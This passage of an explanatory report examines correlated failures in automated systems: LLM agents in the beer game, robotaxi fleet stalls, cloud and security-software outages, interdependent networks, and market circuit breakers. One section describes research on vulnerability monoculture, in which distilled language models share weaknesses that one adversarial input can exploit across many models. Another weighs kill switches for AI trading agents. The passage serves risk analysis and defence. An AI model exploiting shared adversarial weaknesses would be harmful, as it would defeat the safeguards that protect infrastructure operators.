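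Identical forecasting rules add to the swings. When all four stages average over five weeks, the busy week drops out of each average after the same interval, and the corrections reinforce one another. If the window lengths differed so that these corrections never coincided, and each stage kept the same ratio of lead time to window, the figure of 37.7 would fall to about 20.

Orders from shops that buy from the same factory can also rise and fall together. If the shops all buy the same forecast and it is too high, their excess orders add up, like the battery owners' errors in the earlier example, instead of partly cancelling. This would not happen if the shops only used the same formula on separate sales records.

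All of this assumes that deliveries take a fixed time. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2019) models companies that have to forecast a varying lead time as well as demand, which adds a second source of forecasting error.

### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order, and pays for unsold stock and for orders they cannot yet fill. Together the players try to keep their total cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

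In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models. Customer demand was 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on. They repeated the 25-week game 30 times with each model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech.

Older models had roughly double the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, had costs 77% lower. With the best combination of instructions, shared data and spending limits, the saving reached 80%. These percentages are approximate because the average costs that Long and colleagues report for the two models imply different student costs, of about 5,900 and 6,900.

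| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Some games went much worse than average. GPT-5 mini's worst result was more than twice its own average and well above the students' average, although customer demand was the same in every game. Orders from the retailer's agent varied little between games, but those from the distributor and factory varied widely, and the differences tended to grow over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents were creating the disturbance themselves.

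Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers from the model did not help. The researchers conclude that the model lacks a sound rule for managing stock. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a fixed bad rule would produce the same bad orders in every game. Some votes were probably close enough to go either way, and the supply chain then amplified the resulting differences in orders.

Sharing a little information generally helped more than sharing a lot. When a central program gave every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Sharing data on stock and deliveries under way usually helps people, but here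 it often made the swings larger.

A simple spending limit also reduced costs by preventing the huge orders that an agent may place when it runs out of beer. Costs fell by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which seldom needed the limit.

The largest improvement came from training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. All four agents then used copies of the same trained model. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs made orders only slightly steadier, and the extreme orders remained.

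This is a point in favour of a monoculture. The best shared model's advantage may come mainly from learning at all four positions in the chain. Long and colleagues emphasise instead that the separate models never learned about costs elsewhere in the chain, but their best shared model was also rewarded for each agent's own costs. One company could train such a model for its own warehouses, but four independent companies would have to pool their records.

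The experiments provide little evidence about chains that mix models from different suppliers. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates the beer game with some agents that reason shallowly and others that try to anticipate the whole chain, and interprets the bullwhip effect as a result of friction between the two types. If that is right, a capable agent might perform worse alongside one that reasons shallowly than alongside a copy of itself.

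The beer game is also an easy test in some ways. It has one product and no rival buyers, and it is so well known that the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. The test of the trained model did at least use a different demand pattern from the random demand used in training. But a simulation this simple does not show that AI agents would cut a real company's costs by 80%.

### Navigation services and the alternative road

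A navigation service can create a similar overshoot on roads, with travel time in place of stock. Suppose 3,000 cars an hour cross a town. The main road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. A side road takes 25 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 50 cars an hour. If everyone uses the main road, the trip takes 40 minutes.

A single driver who follows a phone's suggestion to take the side road saves 15 minutes. If 300 drivers an hour follow it, their trip takes 31 minutes, and drivers who stay on the main road also gain because their trip falls to 37 minutes. Both roads take 35 minutes when 500 cars an hour use the side road. If 1,500 use it, the side road takes 55 minutes and the main road only 25. At that point, the advice that helped a few drivers has moved the congestion to a smaller road, where it may also delay buses and residents.

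The service will then detect that the main road is faster and send drivers back. If its data are out of date and most drivers follow its directions, traffic can swing between the two roads, much as Hirth's identical batteries could flip between two cheap hours. Fresher data shorten the delay, but persuading more drivers to follow the directions raises the gain.

Randomised advice avoids the swing. If the service sends each driver to the side road with a probability of one in six, about 500 cars an hour will go there, typically varying by only 20. But the service has to know the right probability, which changes after every crash. With coordinated advice, the service instead counts the drivers already sent to the side road and predicts the travel time when they get there.

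Coordination within one company may not be enough to prevent congestion. Suppose two services each calculate that 500 cars should take the side road, and each assumes that the other's customers will stay on the main road. Together they send 1,000, and the side road becomes 15 minutes slower than the main one. They could avoid this by sharing their planned routes or learning from experience how each other's customers respond.

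To minimize average travel time, a coordinator would send 750 cars an hour to the side road. The average would fall from 35 minutes to about 34.4, but the drivers sent there would take 40 minutes while everyone else took 32.5. A service that promises each customer the fastest route has no reason to do this. The gain in this example is also so small that a city might reasonably prefer to keep traffic off the side road.

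### The San Francisco power cut

Drivers can ignore the directions on their phones, but a company that runs driverless taxis controls every car in its fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Driverless taxis owned by Waymo, a sister company of Google, then stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

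According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treated junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. On the day of this larger power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while waiting for an answer.

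A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped at first but that requests built up as the power cut continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo had about 70 remote workers for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose all 70 workers are on duty and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. If 800 cars each need help after every 20 minutes of driving, fewer than 40 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If they need help after every five minutes of driving, the workers can't keep up, and more than half the cars will soon be standing still. A small team is enough on an ordinary day because cars run into difficulty largely independently, but the power cut made all the cars uncertain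 at once.

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes to a state regulator. It told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, and some reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars had mistaken stoppages for cars. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, observed that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. The stoppage had therefore begun with a common cause and partly become a cascade. A remote worker who dealt with each car separately might not be able to free one until someone had moved another.

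The backlog also affected the phone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. City staff called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

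Waymo blames the dark signals for most of the gridlock, and city officials agree that traffic jammed almost as soon as the lights went out. It is therefore impossible to say how much worse the robotaxis made it. The autonomous-vehicle researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair, but the software and its management are hard to separate, because the number of workers needed depended on how cautious the cars were, and enough workers would have made even the cautious cars adequate.

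Waymo eventually suspended its service and brought the cars back in waves. It had waited so that passengers could reach their destinations. It has since revised its emergency procedures, trained more staff and given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it would not say how many workers it had added or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. From July 2026, California law requires such companies to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds.

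Waymo told the same hearing that its cars have 88% fewer serious crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it covers only individual crashes and leaves out harms such as an ambulance waiting 40 minutes behind a stationary car. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on most days and still cause new problems in an emergency.

### Other fleet failures in 2026

A more abrupt stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). About 100 cars stopped, some in fast-moving traffic. Police suspected a system failure and said nobody was hurt.

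Baidu had not explained the cause of the outage when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April. According to an unofficial account, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. The article also reports that several other vehicles hit the stationary cars, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because the emergency button brought no help.

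If this account is correct, the cars all lost the same link at the same moment, which is a simpler cause than in San Francisco, where cars competed for a small team's attention. Stopping is dangerous when 100 cars do it on a city's ring roads, even if it may be the safest response for a single car on a quiet street. A draft national standard in China would require cars to handle such a loss by themselves instead of relying on remote helpers.

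The authorities suspended new permits for all companies, so Baidu's rivals could not add cars, though their existing services kept running. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were available again by July.

In another San Francisco incident, heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The traffic jam disabled the cars, which then became obstacles themselves, so better software for junctions where the traffic lights have failed would not have helped.

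On 18 November, Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, though at least two cars still got stuck.

Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. A software update followed, but another car later entered a flooded street in Atlanta. Programming the cars to avoid water may have replaced one error with another, since a car that stops at a puddle can block a junction as much as one that has broken down.

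The day before the San Francisco flood, California had barred Waymo from its freeways. The climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) says in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone. Waymo responded by taking its cars off freeways in every city it served, which changed the routes of thousands of cars. This was a sensible precaution because the cars share software, so any of the others might have made the same mistake.

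## Shared suppliers and failures that cross sectors

In San Francisco, a failure in the electricity network spread to the roads, where taxis stalled. The taxis then affected the electricity network in a small way by obstructing firefighters on their way to the burning substation. In theory, two networks that depend on each other can both collapse after damage that either could have survived alone.

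### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple model to study how failures spread between two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, which gets its electricity from that same station. The links within each network are random. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected part of its own network.

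Suppose an earthquake destroys some of the power stations. Others lose their connection to the main part of the grid and stop. The computers that relied on any of these stations shut down, which cuts more computers off from the main part of their own network. The power stations that those computers controlled then stop too, and the failures continue back and forth between the two networks.

If nodes average four links and the earthquake destroys 45% of the power stations, the model's equations show that a grid that needed no computers would keep 46% of its stations working. If the stations do need computers, the working share falls in steps from 46% to 35%, 28%, 21% and 11%, and after that nothing works.

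To find how much damage each arrangement can take, let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *P* the share that still work at the end. A node has *kP* links to working nodes on average, and in a large random network the chance that it has none is e^(−*kP*). In a single network, a node works if it survived and has at least one such link, so

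*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

With *x* = *kP*, this becomes *kp* = *x*/(1 − e^(−*x*)). For any positive *x* the right side is above 1, and it approaches 1 as *x* shrinks to zero. A large working part can therefore exist only if *p* is above 1/*k*. With four links per node, the large working part lasts until about 75% of the nodes are gone.

In the pair of networks, the node's partner also needs a link to a working node, so the bracket appears twice:

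*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))², or *kp* = *x*/(1 − e^(−*x*))².

The minimum of the right side is now 2.4554, at *x* = 1.2564, so the threshold for *p* is 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the threshold is 0.61, and the pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes are gone.

The pair also collapses more suddenly than a single network, whose working part shrinks gradually to nothing as the damage increases. Just before the threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and slightly more damage leaves none working.

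Hubs, the nodes with the most links, help a single network withstand random damage because they hold it together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub stops if its partner in the other network stops, and that partner may be a poorly connected node that is easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that among interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node, those where the number varied more were more vulnerable to random failures.

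### Partial dependence and helpful links

Real networks seldom depend on each other this completely. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models the case where only some of the nodes in one network need the other. If every computer needs a power station but fewer than about 21% of power stations need a computer, the computer network declines gradually instead of collapsing at once. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks, so the damage is greater than in a single network.

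Geography may weaken this protection. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studies networks laid out like a chessboard, where nodes link only to their neighbours. Any degree of dependence between two such networks made their collapse sudden. A fully dependent pair collapsed after losing about 17% of its nodes, compared with 41% for a single network. Power lines and cables also mostly connect nearby places, though grids have some long-distance links.

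A more basic objection is that in all these models the computers can only do harm, by failing. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) included the computers' useful role in controlling the grid. They calculated how power flows through a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and added a communications network with a similar layout. A control centre used this network to find overloaded lines and relieve them by reducing supply or demand.

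When Korkali and colleagues removed 5% of the nodes at random, more of the grid survived if more of it was connected to the control centre, even when a loss of power could disable the communications equipment. More connections did harm only in an extreme version of the model, where generators and customers shut down immediately if the communications at their location failed. They consider that version unrealistic because engineers design systems to prevent such shutdowns.

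The study's control centre always chose the best action for the measurements it had, so the results don't cover a supplier that sends the same wrong command everywhere. But the study shows that what matters most about a dependency is whether a node that loses the other network stops or keeps working with less support.

### The loop between AI and electricity

Suppose a power company relies on an AI service to choose its reserves, and the service runs in a data centre. If a power cut disables the data centre, the company may choose its reserves badly, which could cause another power cut. Parts of this loop exist today, and each part has some kind of backup.

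| Link in the loop | How far it exists today | Main backup | What could defeat the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres need the grid | Fully | Batteries and generators | A blackout that outlasts the fuel |
| AI services need data centres | Fully | Copies in other regions | A hidden dependence on one region |
| Grid operators need AI services | Mostly for advice, occasionally for action | Older software and manual work | Staff who are out of practice |
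| Grid equipment needs commands from operators | Partly | Relays and other local controls | A problem that no device can detect locally |

The third link is the weakest. Most of the control-room tools described earlier only advise operators, and Swissgrid's operators did the Optimizer's work by hand until 2025. A tool that runs on the utility's own computers does not depend on a distant data centre.

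Managers may not know about all the AI tools their company depends on. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval or records, such as a public chatbot that helps an engineer with troubleshooting. A company can't arrange a backup for a tool if it doesn't know that its engineers rely on it.

The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one good backup anywhere in the loop is enough to keep it weak. If an AI service loses power in 10% of local blackouts, and its loss causes another local blackout 20% of the time, each blackout causes an average of 0.02 further ones through this loop. Without backup power for the data centre, the service would lose power in every local blackout, and the figure would be 0.2. It would reach 1, the point at which blackouts could keep causing one another, only if the grid also always failed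 without the AI service.

A long blackout can make several backups fail at once. Restoring power in Spain took almost 16 hours in 2025, and an AI service whose generators ran out of fuel after 12 hours would fail while operators were still reconnecting the grid. Data centres can also disturb the grid by switching to backup power together, as some did in Virginia in 2024.

Kolt and colleagues describe a hypothetical loop through another sector, in which AI systems control the water supply that cools AI data centres. Protection against this loop would again depend on whether the water system could run safely without the AI.

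One supplier's failure can disrupt many sectors at once while the power stays on, and this has happened repeatedly. The loop between AI and electricity is, for now, too weak to be the main concern.

### Three failures through shared software

Three companies have published detailed accounts of such failures. CrowdStrike sells security software, AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for websites. The table draws mainly on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* and the account that Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of its outage. The number of CrowdStrike devices comes from Microsoft, as reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

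| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty configuration file | Two copies of a program that erased a database's addresses | An oversized input file for a machine-learning model |
| Speed | Computers could receive the file during a 78-minute window | New connections failed immediately | Errors spread within minutes |
| Reach | About 8.5 million Windows devices | One cloud region and some services elsewhere | Most of the company's core traffic |
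| Time to remove the original fault | 1 hour 18 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Time to recover | Almost 11 days to reach 99% | About 14½ hours for most services | About 5½ hours |

CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of check was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Testing did not reveal the mismatch because the tests accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July 2024, a new file required a particular value for that input. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

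A separate validation program had approved the file because it also assumed that there were 21 inputs. The AI checkers described earlier have a similar weakness, since they favour models that make mistakes like their own. CrowdStrike says that this part of its product matches patterns and is separate from its AI, so the failure came from fixed-rule automation.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These smaller files did not go through the same stages. Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet received it, but computers that had received it were crashing and restarting repeatedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the disruption reached airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare.

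The AWS failure began in the automation that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program wrote plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another program applied them. The copies ran in separate locations so that the others could continue if one failed. On 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it acted, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses, and the automation could not restore them.

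The slow copy had acted on old information, like the batteries that responded to an outdated frequency. The three copies protected AWS against one of them stopping, but this fault arose because two were working at the same time.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then a cascade had started inside AWS. The system that manages its physical servers relied on DynamoDB to stay in contact with them. When the database returned, the system had to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue, creating a backlog similar to the one that stopped Waymo's cars. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. A further backlog delayed network connections for new servers. Automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service until engineers switched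 off the automatic response.

Backups helped only partly. Servers that customers were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. AWS's support centre also moved to another region as planned, but an account system returned wrong data to it, which blocked legitimate customers. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that system only if it failed to respond. A company that prepares only for the loss of an AI service would likewise be unprepared for wrong output from it. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was unavailable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

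The Cloudflare outage involved a machine-learning model that scores how likely it is that each website request comes from a bot. The model reads a file listing the features, or characteristics of a request, that it should consider. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The software could hold 200 features and normally used about 60, but the faulty file had more than 200. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120.)

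On Cloudflare's newer software, the oversized file caused a crash, and visitors saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that within minutes a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked were failing. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. Wrong scores are harder to notice than a crash, and in infrastructure they could be more dangerous.

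Cloudflare was changing its database gradually, so some of the new files were good and others were bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Gradual changes usually limit damage, but this one did not because each new file went to the whole network.

Because the model needed fresh data, Cloudflare had built a channel that could alter every machine within minutes. This outage spread through that channel; the model's predictions did not cause it. A grid forecaster or trading program that needs frequent updates may require a similar channel, which would carry the same danger.

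In all three cases, engineers removed the original fault within about three hours, but recovery times varied far more. Cloudflare could send out a good file and restart its software, but CrowdStrike's update had crashed the computers that needed the repair. An infrastructure operator should therefore ask a supplier both how quickly it could withdraw a bad update and how its equipment would recover afterwards.

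These failures reached several sectors because companies in those sectors had bought the same service. None was a mutual collapse of the kind that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. The three companies reported mainly on their own systems, so their reports are little help in judging how well power or water companies coped.

### Measuring dependence on suppliers

Market share is a poor guide to this kind of risk. Less than 1% of Windows devices crashed in the July 2024 outage, by Microsoft's count, yet hospitals and airlines could not work normally. A hospital with 1,000 computers may have to turn patients away if it loses the ten that run its records.

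Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the most cloud services, but their share of total sales does not measure how many power or water companies a failure at one of them would disrupt. Figures for AI models have the same limitation. The 80.5% share that Kohli used for the largest provider describes chatbot users in general, not infrastructure operators. A more useful figure would be the share of a sector's essential tasks that would stop, or continue only by hand, if a particular supplier failed.

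Calculating that share requires looking beyond direct suppliers. Suppose ten utilities buy AI tools from five companies, with two utilities using each. A failure at one company affects two utilities. If four of the companies build on the same language model, a fault in that model affects eight utilities. If all five rent computers in the same cloud region, an outage there affects all ten. Thapa and colleagues therefore count data, hardware, cloud providers and update channels as part of the AI supply chain.

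Even suppliers can overlook such links. During the outage in Virginia, some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries in any AWS region. A defect made Redshift look up users through a service in Virginia, even when the customer's data were stored elsewhere.

Using fewer suppliers can still reduce total downtime. Suppose ten utilities each run their own system, which is down for 20 hours a year, and a shared cloud system would be down for 5. Sharing would cut their combined downtime from 200 hours a year to 50. But all ten utilities would lose the system at the same time, which would almost never happen if they ran independent ones. The shared system is clearly better for billing, but separate systems may be safer for emergency work in which utilities borrow crews and power from one another.

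### Weaknesses that related models share

Attackers can exploit concentration, and buying models with different names may not prevent this. Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the new model can inherit the stronger one's weaknesses along with its abilities. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, which other companies had created.

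Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of shared vulnerability in a group of models. They look for the smallest number of malicious inputs that would together defeat a chosen share of the group, and divide that by the total number of models. If the target is 17 out of 20 models and one input defeats all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own input, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. A low score means an attacker can reuse the same inputs against many models.

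The researchers first tested the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with more varied designs and training generally had higher scores. The researchers then further trained 20 varied programs on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" program. After this, far fewer different inputs were enough to defeat 85% of the group. Each program on its own was about as easy to attack as before, so a buyer who tested them one at a time would have missed the change.

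Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same tendency in language models. Groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a version of Claude Opus had lower estimated scores than the groups they were developed from. The second group's link to Claude rests partly on attribution, because other developers had trained its models on answers said to come from Claude.

The attacker in these tests can examine the models' internal workings, which is realistic for models anyone can download but less so for those a company keeps on its own servers. The tests also do not show that one input could defeat the complete systems of several utilities, which may have different tools, permissions and checks around the model. But a utility that buys a second model as a backup should find out which models were used to train it, and test whether inputs that defeat its main model also defeat the backup.

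## Safeguards that delay, separate or stop automated systems

A backup model may share the main model's weaknesses, so infrastructure also needs safeguards that work even when every model is wrong. For decades, stock exchanges have used one such safeguard, a rule that stops trading for everyone.

### Trading halts

In markets, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a set price move. American exchanges adopted one for the whole market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to the SEC, trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward.

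A halt gives buyers time to arrive, so later sales may move the price less, but it does not change the risk limits that force funds to sell. In the selling loop described earlier, an initial 1% fall grew to 10% when each round of forced sales lowered the price by 0.9 times as much as the round before. The total passes 7% in the twelfth round. If buyers return during the halt and that multiplier drops to 0.45, the total fall is about 7.4%. If none return, the halt only postpones the rest of the fall.

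The prospect of a trading halt can itself make investors sell. Investors who still hold shares when trading stops can't react to further news, so some sell before prices reach the threshold that triggers the halt. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold, which gives others more reason to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically and compares a market with a circuit breaker to one without. In the model, the circuit breaker generally lowered prices, and volatility rose sharply as prices approached the threshold.

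Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study of trades in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. Volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the market neared the threshold for a trading halt, broadly as the researchers' model predicts. The data cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of bad news, because traders are usually nervous after a 6% fall, with or without a circuit breaker.

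Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found evidence against the magnet effect. It studied March 2020, when the pandemic set off the American circuit breaker four times in ten days. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, and on average prices steadied and selling pressure eased afterwards. However, exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and prices might have steadied without the halts. The two studies also looked at different moments, since the futures data cover many falls that never reached the threshold, while the WFE examined the minutes around four halts. The magnet effect is therefore plausible but not firmly established for the American market.

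A circuit breaker does more harm when its threshold is too close to ordinary price movements. China's 5% circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, halted trading on two of its first four days before the authorities abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market and slowed the adjustment of prices to news. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, advises wider thresholds where prices normally swing more, and suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports a similar change with a theoretical model in which tying halts to volatility reduces the magnet effect.

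Thresholds can also become too tight when conditions change. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, had set off its circuit breaker only 12 times by 7 July 2026, six of them that year, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The eighth halt of the year came on 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), when investors sold chip makers' shares because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off, a question that a trading halt cannot settle.

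An exchange can halt trading only on its own market, so trading can also continue elsewhere during a halt. Korean shares stopped trading for 20 minutes on 15 October, but American funds that hold Korean shares may keep trading at such times. Their prices can then drift from the value of the shares they hold, as UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) explains.

### Who would switch off what

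In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or "kill switches", which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a collapse (Breeden, 2026). She raised this as a question for research, not as a plan. The Bank is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

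Some exchanges already have a partial safeguard that covers all kinds of automated trading. Korea's "sidecar" stops automated sell orders for five minutes after a sharp fall in index futures. On 7 July it took effect at 10:23 a.m., but the full circuit breaker still took effect at 1:51 p.m. The sidecar may have slowed the fall, but it did not remove the reasons for selling.

On 4 March 2026, Thailand's stock exchange halted trading after its index fell 8%, then asked its members to send no automated orders from the reopening until the end of the day, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026). Such a request works only if each firm knows which of its orders come from programs and is willing to stop them. A stop aimed at AI would be harder to apply, because an order looks the same to the exchange whether a person, a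 fixed rule or an AI agent chose it.

Several organisations could pull the switch, and each can reach only some of the agents.

| Who acts | What it could stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | All trading on its own market | Trading in related assets elsewhere |
| Trading firm | Its own agents | Other firms' agents |
| Broker | Orders from its clients | Orders that those clients send through other brokers |
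| AI supplier | Every agent that queries its model | Trading programs that agents wrote earlier |

An AI supplier's off switch would also affect customers outside finance. A supplier that shut down a model because of its trading might disable a hospital scheduling tool that uses the same model.

Stopping every AI agent can make a fall in prices worse. Suppose people and programs together are trying to sell $100 million of shares a minute and buy $70 million, and AI agents account for $60 million of the sales and $65 million of the purchases. Without the agents, $40 million of sales would face only $5 million of purchases, and the gap would grow from $30 million to $35 million. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, agents kept prices close to fair value until misleading comments reached them, so a switch that stopped them before then would have removed traders that were helping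 to keep prices accurate.

Stopping only sell orders, as the Korean sidecar does, avoids this problem but also blocks anyone who has a good reason to sell. A firm whose agent stops may have half-finished trades that expose it to further losses, so firms would need to decide beforehand who may close those positions, and how. The trigger would also have to be automatic for the sub-second price jumps described earlier.

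### Random delays

A short delay is sometimes a sufficient safeguard. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their charging rate. Each charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

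The rule addresses the problem of many chargers starting at once, which cheap night tariffs and the regulations' own default settings can cause. Chargers come with default hours that avoid weekday peaks, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Many owners may never change these settings, so a large number of chargers could be due to start at exactly 10 p.m.

Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start together. Demand rises by 700 megawatts, which strains the grid about as much as the failure of a sizeable power station. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by an average of 70 megawatts a minute. About 167 chargers start in an average second, and probably fewer than 220, or about 1.5 megawatts, in the busiest. Grid operators can easily increase supply to match such a smooth rise.

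But ten minutes later the total is still 700 megawatts. If the cars charge for four hours, almost all of them will be charging at the same time despite the delay. Random delays therefore protect the grid's frequency from a sudden jump in demand but do little for an overloaded street transformer, which needs the charging spread over several hours.

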